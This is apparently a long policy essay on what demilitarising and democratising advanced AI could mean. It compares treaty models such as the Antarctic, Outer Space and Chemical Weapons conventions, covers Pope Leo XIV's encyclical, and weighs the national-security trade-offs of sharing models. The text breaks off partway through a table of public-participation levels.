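# Demilitarising and democratising advanced AI, and the demands of national security

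## Who controls advanced AI, and why some want it disarmed and shared

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They can do many kinds of intellectual work, including drafting, programming, analysing documents and solving mathematical problems. The technology is dual-use: it has both civilian and military uses. A company may sell the same model to a hospital, a bank and a defence ministry.

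These models have prompted two political demands. Demilitarisation is any arrangement that removes AI, or some uses of it, from military hands or purposes. Its supporters range from people who want no military AI to people who would settle for a few clauses in a contract. Democratisation means spreading the use, development, profits or governance of AI. Its proposals also vary widely, from free downloads to public votes on what companies may build. Both demands respond to the power that a few companies and governments hold over the technology. Both also raise national security problems, because a state that disarms its AI, or gives its best models to everyone, faces rivals that keep their weapons and use whatever it shares.

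### How developers make and supply a model

To make an AI model, a developer builds a neural network, which consists of layers of connected simple processing units. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes, and the resulting numbers are the model weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on releasing model weights, they capture what the model has learned. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model.

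The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first gather and clean a huge number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples and acquires broad general knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, staff refine this base model by training it further on chosen material, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not. This takes less computing power than pre-training but more human labour. A developer could use this stage to specialise a model in reading medical scans, and a defence contractor could use the same method to specialise the same model in reading satellite photographs. To turn the model into a product, the developer adds features such as a chat window, web access and filters that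 block harmful requests or answers.

Models need compute, meaning chips and processing power, to run as well as to train. Much of their recent improvement has come from letting them work on a question for longer, step by step, which uses more compute per answer. A group that obtains a model's weights therefore still needs machines to run it, and an army or company that wants to run thousands of copies at once needs many more.

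Customers get access to a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers and customers send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface. The provider can refuse or withdraw service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Users can keep running the model whatever the developer later decides, and can retrain it for purposes the developer never intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues for treating misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because release is irreversible, the risks cross borders, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

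Whether a company hosts its model or publishes it affects both demands. A company that hosts its model can cut off a criminal gang, but it can also cut off a ministry, a university or a whole country. If it publishes the model, it loses that power, and anyone can use the model, including armies. Even a hosted model's abilities can spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such answers. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, but it quickly spreads abilities to developers with less money.

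### Why so few companies hold the strongest models

Cost is the main reason so few companies control advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that wants to stay in front also has to keep training new models while it serves its customers. *Leading AI companies*, a page from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company had spent $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

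Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Ownership of compute is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Control of advanced AI is therefore split between the firms that train models and the firms that own the data centres, though Google does both.

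The United States has far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reported that a United Nations scientific panel put the top two countries' joint share at roughly 90%, but that figure covers only the compute behind the world's leading AI systems. American export controls account for part of China's shortfall. Epoch AI expects the Chinese firm Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American chipmaker Nvidia, and its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute through 2025.

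China nonetheless builds many models. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, counts 35 notable Chinese models in 2025 and 59 American ones. The American lead is clearer among the most capable models. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. That is a short lead by the standards of military procurement, where a new aircraft can take a decade or more. The general public can also download models that are only months behind in cyber skills. According to Epoch AI, the strongest open-weight model in that area, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched in October 2026 the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

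### What armed forces do with AI, and what counts as security

Armed forces already use AI for a good deal of desk work and some fighting. Staff use general-purpose models to draft paperwork and summarise intelligence, and cyber units use them to look for weaknesses in software. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group, also lists war-gaming, maintenance forecasts and logistical planning, and mentions that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Armed forces also use software to propose targets. The US military's Project Maven, which began in 2017 with narrower image-recognition software, recognises and classifies possible targets in surveillance data. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage. Most such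 uses are decision support, in which AI informs or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated.

National security is the protection of a state and its people from attack and coercion. Governments decide what it covers, and they have defined it broadly for AI. The Belfer Center study opens with President Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" and President Xi's call for complete self-reliance in the technology. If leadership is a security interest, a chip export, a data centre or a company's terms of service can become a security matter. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security organs on request, and in the United States Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over the company's limits on military use. The study group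 observes that national security now depends in part on the business decisions and ethical standards of private firms. A peace campaigner may therefore worry that a company will serve the army, while a defence planner worries that the same company will refuse.

### Pope Leo XIV's call to disarm AI

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, used one word for both demands. The document is an encyclical, one of the highest forms of teaching in the Catholic Church. He addressed it to everyone, not only Catholics, according to *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Arms Control Association, 2026). He presented it at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended, according to *Pope Leo calls for tighter AI regulation* (The National, 2026).

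In paragraph 110 the Pope defines disarming AI as freeing it from the mentality of "armed" competition. This competition is economic and cognitive as well as military, with rivals racing for stronger algorithms and larger datasets in pursuit of geopolitical or commercial dominance. He rejects the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern", and he wants AI freed "from monopolistic control", open to debate and at home in many cultures. By this definition, a country that kept every model out of its army could still have an AI industry that needed disarming. Sharing AI is part of disarming it, which is why Esparza (2026), in *Disarm*, an article for the Catholic news site Aleteia, calls opening it up an act of "democratization".

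Leo XIV is not rejecting AI. He says so in the same paragraph, and elsewhere in the letter he calls it a valuable tool that can bring real benefits. He does ask for a slower pace of adoption at times, so that laws, independent oversight and public understanding can catch up.

He is more specific about weapons, holding that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. He also holds that militaries must be able to reconstruct how they reached a decision, and that the people who design, train, authorise and use a system must answer for it. He objects to letting speed drive irreversible choices in war, and to any technology that blurs the line between combatants and civilians. He wants a shared national and international framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive.

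These conditions are strict, but they fall short of a ban on military AI, since a demand for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare assumes that some use will continue. Pope Leo XIV calls the theory of just war outdated, yet he keeps the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense", and a government under attack will want to know whether it may defend itself with AI. The hardest cases involve decision support. Leo XIV requires that lethal force stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", but he does not say how to measure that control, and it is not obvious whether an officer who approves targets from a machine's list exercises it. The answer presumably depends on how much time the officer has, what the officer can check and how often officers reject targets.

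His case for sharing starts from an older Catholic doctrine, the universal destination of goods, which holds that the earth's goods exist for everyone and that private property is subordinate to that purpose. He extends it to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, infrastructure and data. He therefore calls for universal access to the technology and to the education people need to use it. He also wants communities to have a say before others have set the standards, and he wants scrutiny of who gets to train models. He applies the same reasoning to alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. He argues that if a few people choose the values, their moral outlook becomes the "invisible infrastructure" of everyone else's tools.

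Several different policies would fit that appeal, and paragraph 110 does not specify one. A government could pay for hosted access in every school, build public data centres, press companies to publish their weights, or leave the models where they are and give citizens power over the companies. Readers have therefore stressed different parts of the letter. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) presents it as part of the Church's long campaign against autonomous weapons, while the Berggruen Institute's *Pope Leo* focuses on how to distribute the wealth that AI creates. A writer for the Vatican Observatory complained that some outlets had reported on the word "disarm" without reading the paragraph that defines it.

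ITIF's *Vatican's AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours innovation-friendly regulation, objects to the talk of monopoly. It points to competition among Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle in cloud computing, and to Amazon and AMD as challengers to Nvidia in chips. It argues that where concentration exists, economies of scale and the need to recover huge research costs help to explain it. This account of the market is plausible and fits the spending figures, but it answers only part of the complaint. Five firms can compete hard on price while the people their products affect have no say over any of them, and a foreign customer of all five may still depend on a single government's export policy.

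At the launch, Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, explained his choice of word by comparing AI to nuclear technology. He said that the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament and that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone. The comparison is helpful up to a point. Countries share reactors and medical isotopes while trying to keep bombs from spreading, and they manage this largely because inspectors can count and guard the fissile material. Model weights are files that can be copied easily, and the copy that helps a pharmacist may also help a military team choose targets. The Pope acknowledged that disarming "is not enough" and that the Church has no technical answers to offer.

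In the encyclical, Leo XIV recommends a realism that begins with the interests, fears and power of the parties and works towards "credible institutions" and "verifiable guarantees", without asking states to trust one another blindly. He criticises both the kind of realism that treats war as inevitable and idealists who pick the facts that suit them. His position is closer to that of the arms controllers than to that of people who would simply renounce the technology, so governments can fairly ask how anyone would check the guarantees.

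In a world of armed states, the Pope's calls to demilitarise AI and to democratise it may conflict, depending on how each is defined. Making models freely available is one way to break a monopoly, but the Belfer Center study group warns that it gives terrorist groups and armed militias, which no treaty binds, a greater capacity to do damage. Keeping the strongest models on a few companies' servers reduces that danger but preserves the concentration of power that the Pope wants to end. Handing control to governments instead would bring the models closer to the armed forces.

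## What demilitarising AI could mean

People who want to demilitarise AI may be asking for any of five things. The broadest demand is that armed forces use no AI at all. A narrower one is to keep AI out of weapons and targeting. An even narrower one is to ban a few named functions, such as attacking people autonomously or deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Other campaigners care more about how AI is developed. They want civilians to control its development, or they want states to stop developing it as part of a military race.

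This order reflects how much an army that already uses AI would have to give up. It doesn't reliably show how much else would change, since a treaty ending the AI race could close more data centres than a ban on robot guns would.

The most useful older treaties to copy when drafting such rules are those on Antarctica, outer space and chemical weapons, because each restricts something different. The Antarctic treaty restricts a place, the outer space treaty restricts mainly a type of weapon, and the chemical weapons treaty restricts a purpose.

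### No military use at all

A complete ban on military use of AI would bind states, their armed forces and the companies that supply them. It would cover an army's payroll and weather forecasts as well as its drones, while hospitals, schools and firms could still use the same models. A defence ministry that opened an account with a model provider would be in breach. A sergeant who used a model on a phone to draft a leave roster would presumably be in breach too, and nobody could police that kind of use.

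Few people call for an end to all military use of AI. Franco Giandana Gigena, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, comes close in the CIVICUS interview *‘Civil society is pushing for transparent, rights-centred AI governance’*. He wants governments to ban "warfare applications" of AI, though that wording might still allow armed forces to use it for administrative work such as payroll. He accepts that a global ban may be hard to achieve, but still wants campaigners to push for "accountability and demilitarisation".

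*The Antarctic Treaty*, which twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed on 1 December 1959, is the legal model for a complete ban. Article I begins "Antarctica shall be used for peaceful purposes only". It prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but permits military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. A navy may therefore carry supplies to a research station, as long as its government notifies the other parties.

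The test is what people are doing, whether or not they wear a uniform. Applied to AI, it would let an army doctor use a model to read a scan but stop a civilian contractor from using the same model to plan an ambush. That is more sensible than banning every account in a defence ministry, but someone would still have to decide whether running a garrison's payroll is a measure of a military nature.

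Antarctica also has a boundary, which AI lacks. The treaty applies south of 60° South, and observers from the parties may go anywhere in that area at any time, whereas copies of one set of model weights can run in a hospital and a military headquarters on different continents. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a history and text of the Outer Space Treaty, describes the Antarctic and space agreements as "nonarmament" treaties, meant to keep weapons out of a place before an arms race reached it. But armies already fight with AI. US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. A complete ban on military AI would require armies to give up something they already have and value.

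### No use in weapons or targeting

The Association for Progressive Communications published the clearest version of this demand, *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, in June 2026 on behalf of a group of organisations and individuals. They call on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "military kill chain", the steps that lead from finding a target to striking it. Their demand covers decision support, software that generates targets, remote biometric surveillance and large language models.

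They argue that a human signature at the end of the process is not enough, because approval at such speed becomes a rubber stamp, and that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm. They would let armies have other AI if suppliers ensured it did not contribute to violations of human rights or the laws of war. They would require a company that cannot prevent such violations to refuse the contract.

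This rule would apply equally to armed forces and their suppliers, including the firms that store and process the data. An army could still use AI for maintenance forecasts and translation. If it used a model to suggest a building to bomb, both the army and the cloud company that hosted the work would break the rule, regardless of who approved the strike.

The same model can do both permitted and forbidden work, so the rule has to apply to the purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does this for poisons. Article II, in the text published by OPCW, the convention's implementing body, counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the rule about intent the general-purpose criterion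 and the one about types and quantities the principle of consistency. Chlorine, the standard example, has many commercial uses. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to harm.

The convention permits some military purposes. Armed forces may work on protection against chemical weapons, and they may hold toxic chemicals for purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare. For example, an army can keep a poisonous rocket fuel because it uses the fuel for thrust. A similar clause for AI might let armed forces use a model for anything except choosing or striking targets.

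This approach suits AI in two respects. The general-purpose criterion covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, and a rule about AI needs the same reach because a list of forbidden models would be out of date within months. The criterion also focuses on how people use a thing. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that an AI system's potential as a weapon depends more on how an army integrates it into operations than on its hardware, and proposes a legal test of intent and capability.

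The principle of consistency is harder to apply to AI. In chemistry, quantity is evidence of purpose. A few grams of a nerve agent may be for testing gas masks, but a warehouse full of it is not. An army can use the same copy of a model for payroll and for targeting, and the amount of compute it uses is little evidence of what it is doing. Inspectors would learn more from what the army had connected to the model, such as live drone footage or the controls of a gun.

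### Bans on named functions

A ban on named functions would still allow most military AI. The best-known target of such a ban is autonomous weapons. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, Owuamanam (2026) takes Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI literally for these weapons. He wants a binding treaty prohibiting autonomous systems from selecting and attacking people without meaningful human control. Spoljaric (2026), the ICRC's president, states the limit more broadly in *No weapon, technology or method of war*, telling the UN Security Council in November that the conduct of hostilities must stay within human control, whatever technology an army uses.

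Limits on the use of AI could be set by a treaty, which would bind the states that joined it, or by a clause in a company's contract, which would bind only that customer. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, wants the limits in law for this reason. In the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he praises companies that oppose fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but argues that basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy.

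A drone that a soldier launches, but that selects a person and fires without anyone's approval, would clearly violate a ban on autonomous attack. A computer that could order a nuclear launch would clearly violate a ban on AI launch decisions. But an AI system that wrongly warns a president of incoming missiles would comply, even though the president might have only minutes to doubt the warning. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) that human judgement is losing ground in military affairs, including in the nuclear domain.

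The same gap exists in ordinary targeting. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) notes that autonomous weapons are a narrow subset of military AI, and that decision support has begun to receive more attention. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the wider discussion began in 2023 and attributes much of the interest in decision support to its reported use in Gaza and Ukraine. To close the gap, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a moratorium until states meet several conditions. One is that a system's speed and scale stay within its users' "cognitive capacities", and another is that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice while a person nominally makes them. If states read those conditions strictly, a function ban could come close to a ban on AI in targeting.

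The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the closest legal model. Article IV bars the parties from placing in Earth orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. A separate paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and forbids bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, much as the Antarctic Treaty does. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* notes that this stricter paragraph presumably does not cover Earth orbit. Military satellites are therefore lawful. Ballistic missiles that cross space on their way to a target are also lawful, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, though some analysts read the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space.

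The history of the Outer Space Treaty suggests that narrow bans are easier to agree on. Between 1959 and 1962 the Western powers proposed barring all military use of outer space. The Soviet Union refused unless the United States also gave up foreign bases that housed missiles, which the West rejected. The U.S. State Department records that agreement became possible in 1963, when Moscow dropped this condition and both sides took up the smaller question of nuclear weapons in orbit. Governments that will not give up military AI might give up the few uses that frighten them most.

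Compliance with limits on military AI would be harder to check than compliance with the 1963 UN resolution on orbital weapons. That resolution had no provisions for verification, but the United States supported it because it thought its tracking systems could detect launches and devices in orbit. A software function is much less visible, and two drones that look identical may differ only in whether a setting requires a person to approve each shot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how arms inspectors used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI.

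Definitions would also matter more. The Outer Space Treaty never defines "weapons of mass destruction", but it has survived because states broadly agree on what the phrase covers. They have no such agreement on "meaningful human control".

### Development under civilian control

Some proposals would restrict who builds AI. A rule of civilian development would bar armed forces from commissioning, directing or training advanced models, and a secret military laboratory would clearly breach it. The rule would bind defence ministries and the developers who might work for them. But on its own, it would let an army buy a finished model and use it for anything.

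Civilian development would be a weak form of demilitarisation, because civilians already do most of the work and their work is one of the main ways armies get AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, as Fujimoto and Benz observe, while private companies lead the development of AI. Gigena told CIVICUS that the US Department of Defense prefers to outsource its software. Google, for example, worked on Project Maven in 2017 and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Privacy International's *Challenging the militarisation of tech* describes how companies from outside the defence industry have become defence contractors by selling drones and cloud storage for military use.

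"Civilian" is also ambiguous. A defence minister is a civilian in most democracies, and so is the head of an arms company. The rule restricts builders, and it would have more force if a civilian body that answered to neither the minister nor the company could also veto military uses of a finished model.

None of the three treaties takes this approach. The Antarctic Treaty does the reverse, since it admits soldiers and restricts what they may do. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is more helpful because it makes states responsible for their companies' space activities and requires states to authorise and continually supervise them. A comparable duty for AI would suit an industry that private firms lead, and it would stop a government from disowning what its contractors built.

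### An end to development driven by military rivalry

The last proposal would bind the competing states, and through them their companies, to stop pursuing military advantage by developing more powerful AI systems. It is the closest of the five to the Pope's wider sense of disarming, which also covers commercial competition.

A ban on a motive is almost impossible to enforce. A government that subsidises chip factories may want both jobs and an edge over its rival, but it can cite only the jobs. Drafters have therefore tried to regulate conduct. Article IX of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a model treaty, would oblige parties to negotiate in good faith on ending "an artificial intelligence arms race", in language that echoes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could breach this obligation by refusing to talk, but bad faith would be hard to prove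 if it talked for ten years and conceded nothing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a much stricter draft. Article I would bar parties from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) "by any means". Work on systems that stay far from that level might continue, but only by parties to the agreement and under international supervision. Training a powerful model in an undeclared data centre would breach the agreement, whatever the developer's motive.

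The strict version would therefore stop a laboratory that had never had a military customer. It would not remove existing military AI, so an army could go on using last year's model to choose targets. For that reason, a peace campaigner and a person worried about superintelligence might both support ending the race and then disagree about what to do next.

### One model with four military jobs

Suppose an army licenses a single general-purpose model from a civilian company. Logistics staff use the model to plan supply routes, analysts use it to summarise intercepted calls and messages, and the cyber unit uses it to find flaws in software. A targeting cell uses it to rank possible targets, and an officer approves each strike. The table shows whether the army may carry on under each rule.

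| Rule | Supply routes | Intercepts | Software flaws | Ranking targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No military use at all | No | No | No | No |
| No use in weapons or targeting | Yes | Yes, unless the summaries help to choose targets | Yes for repairs, no for attacks | No |
| No autonomous attack on people or AI launch of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the officer really decides |
| Civilian control of development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
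| No development driven by military rivalry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A complete ban would cover even harmless-looking supply routes, because an army cannot fight for long without fuel and shells. Under the Antarctic wording, a route for flood relief might count as a peaceful purpose even if soldiers drove the lorries.

Analysis of intercepted calls is harder to classify because it can turn from intelligence work into targeting within two requests. An analyst may ask a model to summarise a week's calls, then ask which speaker is a commander and where he sleeps. Both requests use the same model and data. A rule against AI in targeting would also have to cover what later readers do with the summary.

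The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial precedent for rules on software flaws. It permits work on protection against chemical weapons, and an army could justify looking for flaws in its own networks on similar grounds, if it does so to repair them. But a description of a flaw can help both the person repairing it and someone trying to break in. Drafters would also have to decide whether a cyberattack counts as a weapon. An intrusion that copies files might not, but one that shuts down a hospital's electricity probably should.

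Whether a function ban covers the model that ranks targets depends on how the officer works. If the model ranks 480 targets in an eight-hour shift, one officer has a minute for each. The officer formally makes every decision but could hardly check the evidence, so the Human Rights Watch conditions would rule the arrangement out. The same software might satisfy those conditions if it ranked five targets a day.

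The two rules on development permit all four jobs because they do not cover the use of a finished model. They would restrict how the army gets a better one. If the army retrained the model on its own intercepts, it would be developing AI, which a rule of civilian control would forbid. If the government then paid for a much larger model because a rival's cyber unit was finding flaws faster, that would be development driven by rivalry, which the other rule would restrict.

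The army uses the same model in all of these cases, so a regulator who wanted to stop only some of the work could not simply put the model on a list of banned goods. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* explains that controls on dual-use technology generally target specific uses and mostly cover physical goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 42 countries, covers some software but exempts any that is "generally available to the public". That exemption seems to cover any open-weight model.

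### Disarmament, arms control and responsible use

Disarmament means getting rid of weapons. The OPCW's *Our Work* describes the aim for chemical weapons as the "complete elimination" of stockpiles, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must destroy any they hold. Demilitarisation can happen without destroying anything. The Antarctic Treaty kept military activity off a continent without requiring any government to give up weapons, and an army could lose access to an AI model that civilians continued to use. An army could also scrap its AI weapons but keep using AI for paperwork, which would be disarmament without complete demilitarisation.

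Arms control is meant to make rivals' weapons less dangerous, on the assumption that the rivals will stay armed. Fujimoto and Benz define it as diplomacy that restricts the development, testing, production, deployment or use of specific weapons to reduce instability and the risk of conflict. A ban on autonomous attack could be both arms control and partial demilitarisation, whereas a treaty that let each side keep a thousand autonomous drones would be arms control only. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their military AI without agreeing to limit it.

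"Responsible use" rules are less demanding than demilitarisation, because they permit military AI and regulate how armed forces use it. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) cites two sets of voluntary principles, neither with any means of enforcement. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, and the other comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, aimed to turn agreed principles into practical measures, according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026). Such measures could help, since an army that tests its targeting software should make fewer mistakes. But they do not rule out any military use of AI, so they are not demilitarisation in any of the five senses.

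Public statements often mix these terms. In November 2026, Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's commissioner for human rights, said in a statement, *AI in conflict* (O'Flaherty, 2026), that the time had come to disarm AI. Yet *Európa Tanács* (Ancsy, 2026), a Hungarian news report on the statement, quotes him as saying that the question is no longer whether a military system uses AI but whether humans have meaningful oversight of it. He also accepted that such systems can help protect civilians if armies use them responsibly. A government could do everything he asked and still use a model to rank targets, provided its officers kept real control over the strikes.

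## What democratising AI could mean

A company that promises to democratise AI could mean that more people will use it, build it, profit from it or decide what happens to it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates these four meanings, based mainly on how AI companies use the word. Executives have since popularised a fifth, in which "democratic AI" is AI that democracies lead. The differences matter for security because a country could democratise AI by publishing a model or, in another sense, by voting to restrict access to it.

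### Use, development, profits and governance

Democratising use means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Microsoft, for example, has promised to take it out of "the ivory towers". The main goal is to spread the benefits, such as medical advice for people who live far from a doctor. Developers also learn from wide use about faults and abuses they did not foresee. To widen use, they can lower prices, simplify their products and help customers fit AI into their work, though in some regions people need internet access first.

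People can benefit from an AI model without having access to it. Few people apart from pharmaceutical researchers need a model that discovers drugs, and the same model can discover toxins. Seger and colleagues therefore suggest that a designated user could run it while everyone gets the resulting medicines.

Democratising development means helping more people to design, build and examine AI. Supporters hope for faster innovation, more outside scrutiny and products that suit people whom a few laboratories overlook. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended publishing its model by saying that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese". Other methods besides publishing weights include grants of compute, training courses and tools that require no programming. Coordinated volunteers can also build a model together. More than 1,000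 spent a year on BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, with French government funding and the start-up Hugging Face as coordinator.

Democratising profits means sharing the money that AI makes, without giving the recipients any say over the models. This could cushion people who lose their jobs, narrow the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag, and reward the people whose writing and art trained the models. Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income, and developers could buy licences for their training data. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, a company would commit to donating part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a large fraction of world output, such as 1%. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so at that threshold a company would have to make over $1 trillion in annual profit before it owed anything.

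Democratising governance means spreading influence over whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared. The goal is for decisions to reflect the wishes of the people they affect, and for those who disagree to accept that the process was fair. Each of the methods has a weakness:

- Legislatures and existing regulators need little new machinery, but old political quarrels can stall them and their authority stops at the border.
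- Bodies that bring together companies, academics and campaigners can work internationally, but the agreements that one of them, the Partnership on AI, reached on generative AI were not binding.
- Open consultations attract volunteers, who may not resemble anyone else.
- Citizens' assemblies avoid that problem by choosing a representative sample by lottery and giving its members time with experts, but somebody still has to act on what they decide.

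### When voters choose to restrict access

Seger and colleagues argue that governance must settle conflicts among wider use, wider development and wider profit-sharing. All three are forms of access, which can do harm as well as good. The value of access therefore depends on the interests and values of the people it affects, which a democratic process is supposed to establish. The public already accepts limits on access to some medicines and to laboratories that hold dangerous materials, and it may want similar limits on AI.

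Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model that can design both medicines and toxins. The government holds a referendum, and 60% of voters choose to confine the model to licensed laboratories. Governance has become more democratic, because millions of people have made a decision that a few executives would otherwise have made. Use and development have become narrower, because a student or a small clinic cannot run the model and a start-up cannot adapt it. The effect on profits is uncertain, since the restriction may protect the company from competitors, but voters could tax the proceeds.

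If the executives published the model anyway, they would let more people use and develop AI, but they would overrule the public to do so. Mostaque objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling powerful AI, yet his company alone decided to release its image model to everyone.

The case for putting governance first is convincing, but it depends on who votes and what they know. People abroad who had no vote might suffer from the toxins or go without the medicines. Officials might keep evidence about the danger secret from voters. A majority could also decide that only the army may use a model, which would be democratic governance with almost no access for anyone else. Restrictions on access can also fail. In 2023 Meta limited its LLaMA model's weights to approved researchers, and a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network.

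Seger and colleagues conclude that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead. Few researchers make that distinction in print.

### What researchers mean by the word

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, searched the papers of three leading machine learning conferences and the main archive for language technology, up to November 2023. They extracted every sentence containing the letters "democra", apart from mentions of "democrats", which gave them 4,203 excerpts from 1,709 papers. They used software to remove irrelevant excerpts, such as matches in the names of organisations, then read the remaining 2,273 and kept the 916, from 506 papers, in which the writers used the word as part of an argument.

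Two of the researchers coded the first 300 excerpts independently, settled their differences and then coded the rest. They found 213 papers that mentioned democratising something, compared with 67 that described something as necessary or good for democracy. One researcher then recorded what each of the 213 papers proposed to democratise, how and why. In 59% of them the writers did not explain what would bring democratisation about, and in 75% they gave no goal. The goals they did give were usually access, or use by people without expertise. One group wanted to democratise "the cost of pretraining", which presumably means lowering it.

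Excerpts can understate what a paper contains, so the team also read 30 of the papers in full. None of the 30 contained an analysis of what was to be democratised or a plan for doing it. The percentages still depend on one person's coding, and a keyword search misses anyone who discusses public control in other words. The percentages also may not hold for ministers or executives, because the papers are by scientists, who often use the word once in an introduction.

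*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes further, dismissing the democratisation of AI as an economic agenda that offers businesses access but gives communities no control. It also argues that control of large models can hardly be democratised, because building them takes so much expertise, organisation and energy, and it compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful bodies can operate. On governance, the comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because elected governments license and inspect reactors, and Germany's has closed all of the country's reactors. A technology that has to be operated centrally can't be widely developed, but the public can still control it.

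### How much power a public process has

A company can consult the public and then ignore the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "Democracy Levels" to show how much power such exercises transfer, partly modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At each higher level, whoever would otherwise decide alone gives up another part of the decision. The table applies the levels to a company's rule on military customers.

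| Level | What the public process does | How the company sets its rule |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Executives write the rule. |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Executives call a citizens' panel, read its advice and do as they like. |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes the rule. It takes effect unless executives amend or veto it under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | Binds the company | The panel writes the rule, and executives cannot veto it unless it proves unworkable, for example because it is illegal. |
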